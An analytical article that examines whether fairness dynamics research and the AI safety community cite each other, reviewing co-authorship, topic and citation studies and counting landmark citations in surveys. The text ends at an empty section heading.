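# Citation gaps between research on algorithmic fairness dynamics and the AI safety community

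## The two research communities and their basic terms

A citation gap exists when researchers in two fields cite each other less than their overlap in subject would suggest. There may be such a gap between fairness dynamics research and the AI safety community. Fairness dynamics research examines how automated decisions change a population over time and how those changes affect fairness between groups. The AI safety community is made up of researchers who study alignment, agents and catastrophic risk, and who publish through conferences, laboratories and internet forums. Both took shape around the mid-2010s, and both deal with automated systems whose outputs change the conditions those systems later face. Network studies have found few collaborations between the larger fields of AI ethics and AI safety, but fairness dynamics is a small part of AI ethics, and its links to AI safety may be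 closer or looser than average.

### A lending example

A bank uses a machine-learning model to predict which applicants will repay a loan, and it lends to everyone whose predicted chance is above a threshold. One social group starts with lower credit scores on average, so the bank refuses more of its members. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) describes how a refusal may lead to further refusals. The applicant turns to other lenders, each of them checks the applicant's credit file, and the repeated checks lower the applicant's score. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) points out that a lender observes repayment only among people who received a loan. When the bank retrains its model, the new data therefore contain few members of the refused group, and only those whom the old model had rated well. A cycle like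 this, in which a system's outputs shape the data it later learns from, is called a feedback loop.

The credit checks probably do less damage than the missed chance to build a record of repayment. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, note that a refused inquiry harms an applicant little compared with a default. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that credit scores in the United States are noisier indicators of default risk for historically under-served groups, mainly because their credit files hold less information. This finding is consistent with the loop, but it does not by itself show that earlier refusals made the files thin.

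A fairness dynamics researcher would define two distributions of credit scores, one for each group, and a rule for how a loan, a default or a refusal changes a person's score. The researcher would then ask whether a given lending policy widens or narrows the gap between the groups, and whom it harms.

An AI safety researcher would more likely start from the bank's objective. The system maximises profit, its objective contains no term for damage to applicants' credit records, and its actions change the data it will receive later. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, set much of the field's early technical agenda. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, list its five problems as negative side effects, reward hacking (scoring well on a measure while failing at what its designers intended),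 scalable oversight, safe exploration, and robustness to distributional shift. At least three of these apply to the bank. The harm to credit records is a side effect, the changed pool of applicants is a distributional shift, and the bank could learn about refused applicants only by exploring, which means taking the risk of lending to some of them. Fairness researchers have also encountered the problem of exploration. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, warn that exploration can be ethically doubtful, and give the example of deciding bail by a coin flip.

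### Fairness dynamics research

Most work on algorithmic fairness tests a model on a fixed set of data. In the lending case, two common tests are these:

- Demographic parity: the bank approves applicants from both groups at the same rate.
- Equal opportunity: among applicants who would repay, the bank approves both groups at the same rate.

Researchers usually allow a small tolerance, ε. If Ŷ = 1 stands for approval, Y = 1 for repayment and A for group membership, demographic parity requires |P(Ŷ=1 | A=a) − P(Ŷ=1 | A=b)| < ε, and equal opportunity adds the condition Y = 1 to both probabilities. These criteria are static, meaning that they describe a single snapshot of the population and leave out what happens to applicants after the decision.

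Such a test can miss a fall in the disadvantaged group's average credit score. Suppose repayment adds 50 points to a borrower's score and a default subtracts 100. A borrower who repays with probability p then gains 50p − 100(1 − p) points on average, which is a loss when p is below two thirds. If the bank breaks even at p = 0.8 and has no fairness constraint, it lends only to people whose scores will tend to rise. To satisfy demographic parity, it might lower the threshold for the disadvantaged group to p = 0.5, where borrowers lose 25 points each on average. The approval rates would then match and the bank would pass the test, but the group's average score would fall if enough of its loans went to such borrowers. Liu and colleagues proved that both criteria can produce improvement, stagnation or decline, depending on the circumstances.

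The direction of the effect is therefore an open question in each case, and recent work has found some favourable cases. Valdrighi and colleagues compared lending policies on the populations that those policies produce. They derived conditions under which a fairer policy leaves the lender at least as well off as a less fair one that had looked cheaper on the original data.

Research on fairness dynamics formed as a field between about 2016 and 2020. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) traces its beginnings to decisions made in stages, such as hiring in two rounds. The survey's reference list includes a 2016 NeurIPS paper on fairness in sequential learning and several papers from 2018: Liu and colleagues' ICML paper, a study of predictive policing at the conference now called FAccT, Lily Hu and Yiling Chen's model of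 a labour market, and an EC paper on applicants' strategic behaviour. By 2020, the list also includes simulation studies of long-term fairness and the first paper on performative prediction, in which a deployed model changes the outcomes it predicts.

Researchers on algorithmic fairness dynamics are mostly machine-learning theorists, along with economists and computer scientists who borrow economic models. Their conferences are NeurIPS and ICML, which are large general meetings on machine learning; the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT); and the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation (EC).

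### The Markov decision process

Fairness researchers who follow a population over many rounds often use a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a decision-maker who acts repeatedly in a changing world. At each step, the world is in some state, and the decision-maker picks an action and receives a reward. The world then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action. In Gohar and colleagues' lending example, the states are income levels, the actions are to accept or reject, and the reward is the bank's profit.

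A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. The usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, η(π) = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)], where R(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number below one, makes later rewards count for less. Fairness is a further condition on the policy. Return parity, for instance, requires that the expected total rewards for two groups differ by no more than a small amount ε. The meaning of such a condition depends on whose reward it refers to, since a bank can profit equally from two groups without benefiting them equally. Some papers therefore give the applicants a separate reward function from the bank's.

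AI safety researchers use the same formalism. It underlies reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy by trying actions and collecting rewards. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) mapped the vocabulary of published safety papers and found four clusters, one of which is safe reinforcement learning. Fairness and safety theorists can therefore read each other's equations with little translation.

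### The AI safety community

AI safety became a recognisable field at about the same time. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) traces its roots to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the danger that artificial general intelligence might pose to human survival. Many of its members have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, and to longtermism, the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in present choices. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published an ethnography of the community in 2024. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises it as describing a close-knit network that has its own jargon, is active on forums and forecasting platforms and in prize competitions, and is at some risk of intellectual monoculture.

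Much of the community's writing appears outside conferences. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) reported that the field still had no independent conference, although safety workshops had become regular events at NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI, another general AI conference. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI has since begun holding an annual meeting, which draws technical safety researchers and people from ethics and governance. Company laboratories publish their own reports, and much of the discussion takes place on two websites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum.

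Three terms recur in this literature. Alignment means making AI systems behave in accordance with human intentions, which researchers often express mathematically. An agent is a system that can take sequences of actions towards longer-term goals without human supervision. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large-scale harm, for example through AI-assisted bioterrorism or through autonomous systems that pursue goals that conflict with human interests. The most extreme cases are human extinction and a permanent loss of human control.

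The term "agent" can mislead readers of both literatures. In a Markov decision process, the agent is whatever chooses the actions, so a bank's simple approval rule counts as one. The agents in She and colleagues include the system's users and the policymakers around it. Safety researchers who worry about agents usually mean something far more autonomous than either.

Researchers disagree about what "AI safety" covers. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish three conceptions of the field. The Safety Conception includes all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, the Catastrophic Conception is limited wholly or mainly to catastrophic harm from future systems, and the Engineering Conception treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. They defend the Safety Conception. They argue that central topics such as interpretability (the study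 of how a model works internally) concern present systems as much as future ones, and that a field that ranks projects by how much harm they prevent will prevent more harm. They respond to the worry that work on catastrophe would lose out by saying that it would lose only its automatic priority and would be judged on merit. Their reply depends on people agreeing on how to compare a documented harm with a speculative one, and disagreement about that is a large part of what divides the two sides. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also concede that actual usage is often narrower than they would like, and that safety researchers tend to treat bias and privacy as marginal. A study of citations between the two communities needs the narrower usage, because most fairness dynamics research would already belong to AI safety under the Safety Conception, leaving no second community to compare.

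### AI ethics, the wider label

Most published evidence on the separation concerns "AI ethics" as a whole. Bo and colleagues describe AI ethics as a field that formed around principles such as fairness, transparency, privacy, sustainability and accountability, with particular attention to the people AI systems affect. Its best-known venues are FAccT and AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. The field draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology, among other sources, and many of its proposals concern regulation or involving affected communities in design. A paper that proves a theorem about score distributions belongs to this field because it addresses fairness, but it uses the methods of machine-learning theory.

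Research on fairness dynamics is also a small part of AI ethics by volume. Roytburg and Miller counted 2,959 purely ethics papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Pagan and colleagues searched for recent papers on feedback loops in automated decisions and reviewed 24. Their list was not a full census, but ten times as many papers would still be less than a tenth of the ethics total. A figure for collaboration between ethics researchers as a whole and safety researchers could therefore be almost the same whether fairness dynamics researchers worked with safety researchers constantly or never.

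Citation patterns in fairness dynamics may well differ from those in AI ethics as a whole. Fairness dynamics shares conferences and mathematics with AI safety. Engineers sometimes complain that the recommendations of AI ethics are hard to turn into specifications, but that complaint hardly applies to work made up of definitions and proofs. Roytburg and Miller's data also begin in 2020, after most of the founding papers on fairness dynamics had appeared, and their twelve conferences do not include EC.

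### Citations, co-authorships and shared topics

A citation shows that an author knew of a work and thought it worth naming. It has a direction and a date, so reference lists can show that one community reads the other's work but not the reverse. But citation counts treat very different uses alike. For example, Valdrighi and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues in a string of references to earlier findings, and also take their lending model from the same paper. Only the second use shows that the earlier work shaped the later one. Citations also miss ideas that researchers pick up from talks, conversations and forum posts but never credit. A missing citation doesn't show whether an author was unaware of a paper or thought it irrelevant.

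Co-authorship is stronger evidence of contact than citation, because two people who write a paper together must engage with each other's ideas. Roytburg and Miller chose it for this reason, and because they regard citations as a noisy sign of intellectual influence. But a theorist can build on a result for years without writing a paper with the person who proved it, so a lack of joint papers is only indirect evidence of a citation gap. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints, and to keep their author network dense enough to analyse, they dropped everyone with a single paper in the collection, which reduced 20,690 authors to 4,564. That step would remove a researcher from another field whose only paper in the collection was a joint one.

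Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two indexes of mainly peer-reviewed research for AI papers containing forms of "safe", "robust" or "align". They screened 2,783 papers, including some found by following references, and kept 383. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data. The researchers take the result as a sign that AI safety is broader than its reputation. It is, but a search for "robust" was bound to bring in a good deal of ordinary statistical engineering. They caution that their review leaves out LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and much of the work from companies and preprint authors, which is where the narrower AI safety community does much of its writing.

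Counting shared words can overstate or understate how much two papers overlap. Two papers may both use the word "agent" and have little else in common. Two others may contain the same idea under different names, as happens in parallel discovery, when separate groups reach one idea independently, and a keyword search will then find no overlap. A citation gap means there are fewer citations than the shared subject matter would lead us to expect, so if the keywords miss the overlap, a low citation count looks normal. When two groups may have found an idea separately, it is safer to compare their definitions and check whether they describe the same thing before looking at the reference lists.

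## What studies of co-authorship and topics show

No published study appears to have counted the citations between fairness dynamics research and AI safety, or even between AI ethics as a whole and AI safety. The evidence on their separation is indirect. Researchers have mapped who writes papers with whom, grouped papers by what they cite, and used a language model to judge whether papers in one field mention the other. Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship study is the most detailed, and its main finding is that 83.1% of collaborations stay within safety or within ethics. That figure is well above chance, but several of the study's other results are close to chance.

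### How Roytburg and Miller sorted papers and authors

Roytburg and Miller started with the 102,329 papers that twelve conferences published between 2020 and 2025. They drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and 11,831 papers matched at least one. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify whether each matching paper's main topic was AI safety or AI ethics, based on its title and abstract. This left 6,442 papers. About a third of them came from conferences on language processing, 22% from NeurIPS and ICML, and 13% from FAccT.

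Two people checked 120 of the language model's decisions. One agreed with 109 of them and the other with 113. The keywords were less accurate. In a test on 225 hand-labelled papers, the safety list caught 90.7% of the safety papers but wrongly matched 41.3% of the others. The ethics list caught 80% of the ethics papers and wrongly matched 56% of the others. The rates of wrong matches must have been lower in the full run, since only 1,970 of the 15,407 NeurIPS papers matched any keyword.

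The language model removed many irrelevant papers, but the keywords still determined the labels of the rest. A paper's score is the number of safety keywords it matches, divided by the total number of safety and ethics keywords it matches. A score of 1 makes it pure safety, 0 makes it pure ethics, and anything in between makes it mixed. For example, a paper about racial bias in lending that mentions "validation" would count as mixed, because "racial bias" is on the ethics list and "validation" is on the safety list. The final collection had 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed ones.

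Each author's score combines the scores of all their papers. The author network contains only the 4,564 people with at least two papers in the collection. Of these, 1,233 were pure safety authors, 1,003 were pure ethics authors, and 2,328, or 51%, were mixed, meaning they had used vocabulary from both lists. Some of this mixing is noise, because an author with many papers has many chances to use a stray keyword. Even so, the result is evidence against the view that safety and ethics are closed communities.

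### Homophily

A co-authorship network links any two people who have written a paper together. Its homophily is the share of links that join members of the same group.

Suppose there are four safety authors, A, B, C and D, and three ethics authors, X, Y and Z. Every pair of safety authors has written together except C and D, which makes five links. All three ethics authors have written with each other, which makes three more. C has also written with X, and D with Y. The homophily figures are then:

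- Global: 8 of the 10 links stay within a group, so homophily is 80%.
- Safety: 7 links involve a safety author and 5 of them stay within safety, so homophily is 71%.
- Ethics: 5 links involve an ethics author and 3 of them stay within ethics, so homophily is 60%.

The global figure is higher than both group figures because each cross-group link counts against both groups, but only once in the total.

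Roytburg and Miller's results follow the same pattern, at 83.1% globally, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. The global figure can be calculated from the other two. For every cross-group link there must be 0.735/0.265 = 2.77 links within safety and 0.682/0.318 = 2.14 within ethics, so 4.91 of every 5.91 links, or 83.1%, are within a group. The same calculation reproduces the global figure, to within rounding, in the other rows of their table, so they almost certainly used two groups, with no third group for mixed authors.

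A pure safety author and a pure ethics author cannot have written a paper together, because that paper would have to score both 1 and 0. Homophily would therefore have been 100% if the network had contained only pure authors. To get 83.1%, Roytburg and Miller must have assigned the mixed authors to either safety or ethics, by a rule they do not describe. They interpret this figure as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", which cannot be right if half the authors are mixed.

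### Comparing homophily with chance

A homophily figure means little without a baseline. Researchers usually get one from a null model, a randomised version of the network that shows what value to expect by chance. One method keeps the links and shuffles the labels. In the seven-author example, 9 of the 21 possible pairs of authors share a label however the labels are assigned, so average homophily under shuffling is 9/21, or 43%. Four safety labels and three ethics labels can be assigned in 35 ways. Only the original assignment gives homophily as high as 80%, so the probability of getting such a result by chance is 1 in 35, or about 3%.

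Roytburg and Miller used this method and a second one, which keeps each author's number of links but reconnects them at random. They report that homophily was significantly above chance under both (p well below 0.01), but they do not list the chance values. Their figures do allow an estimate for the second method. Safety authors hold about 55% of link ends and ethics authors about 45%, so random reconnection would leave roughly 0.55² + 0.45², or 51%, of links within a group. The observed share, 83.1%, is far higher. The study's strongest result is that authors tend to write with people on their own side.

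However, part of the effect arises because an author's label depends on the same papers that create the author's links. If eight people write one safety paper, it produces 28 links among them and also moves all eight towards the safety label. Any division of authors by topic, such as machine translation against speech recognition, would show high homophily for the same reason. Shuffling the labels does not correct for this, because it breaks the connection between authors' labels and their papers. A better test would compare safety and ethics with two neighbouring specialities that nobody considers estranged. Without that comparison, the 83.1% figure shows that researchers specialise, but not that these two fields are unusually far apart.

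Roytburg and Miller also built a network that links papers with a shared author. Homophily there was lower, at 71.2% globally and only 46.5% for safety papers, which means that more than half of the links involving a safety paper led to an ethics paper. This network may be more useful for studying whether ideas spread between the fields, since a person who has written on both subjects presumably knows something about both.

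### Brokerage

Brokerage measures how far two groups depend on a few people to connect them. Roytburg and Miller paired safety authors with ethics authors and found the shortest chain of co-authors connecting each pair. They then measured the share of these chains that ran through the authors with the most links.

| Measure | Observed | Shuffled labels | Rewired links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-group shortest paths through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
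| Cross-group shortest paths through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Safety–ethics pairs connected within five links | 16.9% | 21.5% | not given |

Roytburg and Miller describe the 58.0% as a sign that communication between the fields depends on a small elite. But the figure was still 52.9% when they assigned the safety and ethics labels at random, because well-connected authors lie on most of the short paths in a network like this one, whichever authors those paths connect. Only about five percentage points are related to the division between safety and ethics, a statistically significant but small difference. The larger difference from the rewired network shows that co-authorship is clustered, as one would expect when people work in teams.

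The abstract also wrongly attributes more than 85% of bridging connections to "just 5% of papers". The figure in the table, 88.1%, is for the top 5% of authors. The error remains in Roytburg and Miller's published version of July 2026. Even if the claim were corrected to refer to authors, it would also be true of the network with shuffled labels, where the figure is 86.4%.

The evidence that the connections are fragile is no stronger. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of paths through the top 1% fell to zero in the real network and in both null models. After they removed 200 authors, the share of paths through the top 5% dropped by 37 percentage points in the real network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired links. On these numbers, the real network decayed more slowly than the null models, although Roytburg and Miller write that it decayed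 much faster.

The homophily figures are better evidence for the importance of bridge authors, people whose papers link the two communities. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, global homophily rose from 83.1% to 90.7%. If the community labels were shuffled, removing these authors would not raise homophily on average, so the best-connected authors do seem to work across the divide more than others. This may be partly because they have written more papers, on more subjects.

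### Distance between authors

The last measure is how many links separate two authors. A co-author is one link away, and a co-author's co-author is two. Five or fewer links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% in the network with shuffled labels. Roytburg and Miller take this as confirmation of a schism.

Their full results are less clear:

| Pairs connected within | Safety–safety | Ethics–ethics | Safety–ethics |
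|---|---|---|---|
| 3 links | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 links | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 links | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At both five and seven links, an ethics author was more likely to be connected to a safety author than to another ethics author. At seven links, the difference between cross-group pairs and the within-group average was one percentage point and not statistically significant. Much of the pattern could be because ethics authors are loosely connected to everyone, including each other.

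The 21.5% baseline is also hard to reproduce. If the labels are random, the expected figure is the average over all pairs of authors. For 1,233 safety authors and 1,003 ethics authors, the percentages in the table average about 18.6%. A baseline of 21.5% suggests that the shuffling also gave labels to mixed authors, who probably have more papers and therefore more co-authors. In that case, the comparison partly measures how well connected the mixed authors are. Against a baseline of 18.6%, the shortfall would be 1.7 points instead of 4.6.

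### How the keywords would label fairness dynamics papers

All of these figures concern AI ethics in general, and the keyword lists make it difficult to extract anything about fairness dynamics. The lists that Roytburg and Miller print in their appendix have no entry for feedback loops, performative prediction, strategic classification, delayed impact or long-term fairness. (They print only about 80 terms for each field, fewer than the totals they state, so the full lists may differ.) Plain "fairness" is missing too, although longer phrases such as "group fairness" and "algorithmic fairness" are there. The label of a fairness dynamics paper would therefore depend on its incidental wording:

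| Listed phrases in the paper | Label |
|---|---|
| "group fairness" or "disparate impact" | pure ethics |
| "group fairness" and "distributional shift" | mixed |
| "strategic manipulation" | pure safety |
| none, for example a paper on "performative prediction" | left out |

The safety list includes "strategic manipulation" under deception and evasion of oversight. In work on strategic classification, where the people being judged can change their features to get a better result, the same phrase could describe loan applicants who adjust their finances to pass a credit test. If a researcher wrote a paper of that kind and later wrote one on reward hacking, Roytburg and Miller's method could label them a pure safety author and miss their move from one community to the other.

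The language-model filter adds another uncertainty. Its instructions define AI ethics as including bias and fairness, and AI safety as including robustness and unforeseen negative consequences, but a theoretical paper on how borrowers respond to a lending rule might fit neither definition well. So the study cannot show whether fairness dynamics researchers are closer to AI safety than other ethics researchers are.

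### Citation communities around FAccT

An older study did use citations. Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Four Years of FAccT*, collected the papers from the conference's meetings of 2018 to 2021, together with the papers that cited them and the papers they cited. An algorithm then divided this network into communities, groups of papers that cite each other more than chance would predict. It searches for the division that maximises a quantity called directed modularity:

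Q = (1/m) Σ [Aᵢⱼ − kᵢⁱⁿ kⱼᵒᵘᵗ / m] δ(cᵢ, cⱼ)

Here m is the total number of citations, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if paper j cites paper i and 0 otherwise. kᵢⁱⁿ is the number of times other papers cite paper i, and kⱼᵒᵘᵗ is the number of papers that j cites. Their product divided by m is the null model, which is roughly the number of citations from j to i expected if references were assigned at random. The last factor, δ, is 1 when the two papers are in the same community and 0 otherwise, so only pairs within a community count.

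Laufer and colleagues named each community after reading its papers' titles and counting the most frequent words in them. These were the ten largest:

- social science, ethics and accountability
- fairness and machine learning
- explainability
- bias in word embeddings (numerical representations of words)
- bias in computer vision
- privacy and security
- recommender systems
- sponsored search and news media
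- racial disparities
- strategic responses

*Strategic Classification*, by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, was the most-cited paper in the strategic responses community. Research on people who game decision rules was therefore prominent enough around FAccT to form its own community, separate from the main one on fairness and machine learning. None of the ten communities is labeled "AI safety".

The absence is only modest evidence that safety researchers were not citing FAccT papers. The network included any indexed paper that cited FAccT work, so heavy citation from AI safety would probably have produced a visible cluster. But a few dozen safety papers could easily have ended up in the machine learning or privacy community. Laufer and colleagues' diagram shows the size of each community as a circle and the volume of citations between communities as lines, but they give no counts. The diagram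 uses a citation database that ends with the 2020 conference, and a second database that also covers 2021 gave very similar results. Both databases are incomplete. The map therefore describes FAccT's early years, before the recent growth in safety research.

Laufer and colleagues also sorted the conference's papers by hand, and assigned 17% of them to a topic called long-term or social impact. This topic includes strategic behaviour, sequential decisions and feedback loops, which are all parts of fairness dynamics, but it also includes polarisation, trust and disinformation. Trust and disinformation made up the largest share. They downloaded 224 papers, so 17% is about 38. Fewer than that must have been about fairness dynamics over the four years, which made the subject a minority interest even at its best-known specialist conference.

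### Reviews and maps of AI safety

Studies that begin from the safety side have a similar problem, because their selection rules tend to exclude fairness dynamics. To be included in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's 2025 review of 383 safety papers, a paper had to match "safe", "robust" or "align", give a need for safe AI as part of its motivation, and make a contribution that was not specific to one application. A paper on how loan decisions change credit scores could easily fail all three tests, even though the review has a category for non-stationary distributions (data that change over time), where research on feedback loops would seem to belong.

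The review found a further 117 candidate papers by following references from eleven influential safety papers. If there is a citation gap, this method also under-represents research on fairness dynamics, because papers that safety researchers don't cite won't turn up. The review's contents therefore can't show that the two literatures have little in common, since the search would have missed most of the overlap.

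*What holds AI safety together?*, a LessWrong post by a group of social science PhD students, maps only the safety community. It is a smaller study, covering 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. The students chose the papers by hand from landmark papers, forum discussions and expert reading lists, to represent what practitioners regard as the canon. To stop papers with many authors from dominating the network, they gave each link between co-authors on a paper with n authors a weight of 1/√(n−1).

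More than 95% of the authors belonged to a single connected network. Fewer than 10% had different affiliations on different papers, yet these people made up over 60% of the top quarter of authors, ranked by how many shortest paths ran through them. AI safety therefore also relies on a small number of people to connect its own researchers. Finding this pattern inside one densely connected field is another reason not to treat the reliance on a few people to link safety and ethics as a sign of a schism.

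The map does not include the fairness community, so it cannot measure that community's distance from AI safety. Several readers also thought that 200 papers was too few. One pointed out that a single fellowship programme, MATS, had contributed to about 185 papers. The students replied that they planned to test a larger collection and to compare AI safety with another field, a kind of comparison that the safety–ethics studies lack. They were considering research on AI capabilities or an unrelated technology such as blockchain.

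### Whether papers mention the other field

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) comes closest to measuring citation between the fields. It compares 1,775 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers are the complete proceedings of FAccT and AIES since 2018. For safety, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who also wrote the 2025 safety review, extended their earlier collection with papers and preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, so the study covers some work that conference-based studies miss. They used a language model to judge from the full texts whether each paper referred to the other field at all.

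By this measure, 75% of ethics papers never referred to AI safety, while 60% of safety papers never referred to AI ethics.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also rated how seriously each paper discussed the other field and how far it combined ideas from both. They classed 95.4% of papers as disengaged. This figure doesn't directly measure a citation gap, because a paper that cites the other field in passing still counts as disengaged. Many of these papers may also have had no reason to discuss the other field. A paper on handling mislabelled images, for instance, has little connection to AI ethics. As with the co-authorship studies, there is no comparison figure for how often papers in two ordinary neighbouring fields mention each other.

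The ratings are also somewhat uncertain. When the researchers rated 272 of the papers themselves, their agreement with the model was modest, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). These figures rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers looked at the model's reasons and revised some of their own ratings, so the higher figures are not independent of the model. The researchers describe no separate check of the yes-or-no judgement about references, on which the 75% and 60% depend.

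When the two fields engage with each other, they mostly discuss values and governance, and seldom technical methods. None of the 59 papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed as building bridges between the fields dealt with robustness to attacks or unusual inputs, compared with 20% of the disengaged papers. Papers that engaged with the other field often named discrimination as a risk, but they were somewhat less likely than disengaged papers to work on methods for fairness (18–25%, against 30%), although the individual differences were not statistically significant. Fairness dynamics and AI safety have more mathematics in common than political concerns, so if this pattern applies to them, they have the least contact in the area where they overlap most.

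Some evidence suggests that the two fields are converging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the fields' titles and abstracts had grown more similar over the years, mainly because safety papers had become more like ethics papers. They warn that recent increases may partly reflect researchers using the same AI tools to write.

### Why nobody has counted the citations

Two of these teams considered citation data and decided against it. Roytburg and Miller mention that the data are noisy and that the direction of citations complicates the analysis. *What holds AI safety together?* reports finding no convincing way to adjust for time in a field of fast-moving posts and preprints. It adds that co-authorship is easier to interpret than a citation, which can express approval or criticism. These reasons are sensible for a study of collaboration but weaker for a study of whether one community reads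 the other, because that question is about direction.

*Whose fairness?* (2026) compares the number of citations within a collection of 692 papers on AI bias with the number from everywhere else. It reports that general fairness research relies heavily on its own foundational papers. It divides the collection into topics such as health, language models and recommender systems, but AI safety is not among the groups it ranks.

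Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research*, studied a much larger database going back to 1950. Early AI researchers often cited philosophy, geography and art, while modern ones mainly cite mathematics and computer science. Social scientists and others, in turn, have not cited AI research in proportion to its growing output. Frank and colleagues suggest that outsiders find it harder to follow a field that publishes in specialised conferences and is increasingly based in industry. The conference explanation applies less to fairness dynamics and AI safety, which share NeurIPS and ICML, but the industry explanation may apply more because company laboratories publish much safety research in their own reports.

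A small field will receive few citations even if nobody ignores it, so a count of citations between fairness dynamics and AI safety would need to be adjusted for field size. For example, if safety papers received 5% of all citations in a database, and fairness dynamics papers made 2,000 references to papers in it, 100 of those references would go to safety papers by chance. If only 20 did, the rate would be a fifth of the rate expected by chance. The expected count of 100 is calculated in the same way as the expected term in Laufer and colleagues' modularity formula.

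Even that baseline would be incomplete, because researchers do not choose references at random. Papers on fairness and papers on jailbreaking chatbots should rarely cite each other, so a low citation count between them would not indicate a gap.

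## Who cites whom in surveys, agendas and reports

Three surveys of fairness dynamics and one AI safety agenda cite no landmark work from the other field, although together they cite 19 of a possible 22 from their own. They do cite some less prominent work from the other field. Surveys and agendas are meant to name the works a reader should know, so a missing reference is more informative there than in an ordinary paper. This is a small test, and a full count of citations between the two fields would need a large database and a correction for field size.

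### How the count works

The count uses two fixed lists of six landmark works each. A work counts as cited if it appears anywhere in a document's reference list.

The fairness dynamics landmarks are:

- *Strategic Classification* by Hardt and colleagues (2016), on people who change their features to get a better decision
- *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* by Liu and colleagues (2018), on how lending rules change credit scores
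- *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* by Ensign and colleagues (2018)
- *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* by Milli and colleagues (2019), on the burden that defences against gaming place on the people judged
- *Fairness Is Not Static* by D'Amour and colleagues (2020), a set of simulations
- *Performative Prediction* by Perdomo and colleagues (2020), on models that change the data they predict

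The AI safety landmarks are:

- *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book of 2014
- *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Amodei and colleagues (2016)
- *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* by Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), on how measures fail once someone optimises them
- *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book of 2019
- *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* by Krueger and colleagues (2020), on systems that change their own input data
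- *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* by Skalse and colleagues (2022)

A landmark counts only if it came out in an earlier calendar year than the document, because authors can easily miss a paper that appears while they are writing.

The three fairness documents are Gohar and colleagues' survey of long-term fairness, Pagan and colleagues' classification of feedback loops, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), which reviews the research that followed Perdomo and colleagues' paper. On the safety side, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, by Critch and Krueger (2020), describes 29 research directions that might reduce the risk of human extinction from AI.

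| Document | Year | Other side's landmarks cited | Own side's landmarks cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pagan and colleagues | 2023 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Hardt and Mendler-Dünner | 2023 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Gohar and colleagues | 2024 | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Critch and Krueger | 2020 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Critch and Krueger's agenda is dated June 2020, so the date rule removes two landmarks from each list for it. Including the two fairness papers from 2020 would only change its score from 0 of 4 to 0 of 6.

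The "Hardt et al. 2016" entry in Critch and Krueger's list is *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, the source of one of the static fairness tests. It is easy to miscount as a citation of *Strategic Classification*.

### Reading the own-side scores

The last column is a check on the lists. Surveys of fairness dynamics make 16 of a possible 18 citations to the fairness landmarks, so the fairness list does contain works that people in the field regard as basic. If the surveys seldom cited those works, their failure to cite the safety landmarks would mean little. The safety list has had a much weaker test, since only one document tests it.

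However, the fairness scores are partly a result of overlaps in authorship and starting papers. Moritz Hardt is an author of four of the six fairness landmarks and of one of the three surveys. Pagan and colleagues began their literature search from four papers, three of which are landmarks. Gohar and colleagues began from a set that includes two. These overlaps account for nine of the 16 citations. The authors made seven of the other nine possible citations, which is still a high rate.

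### What the authors' searches could have found

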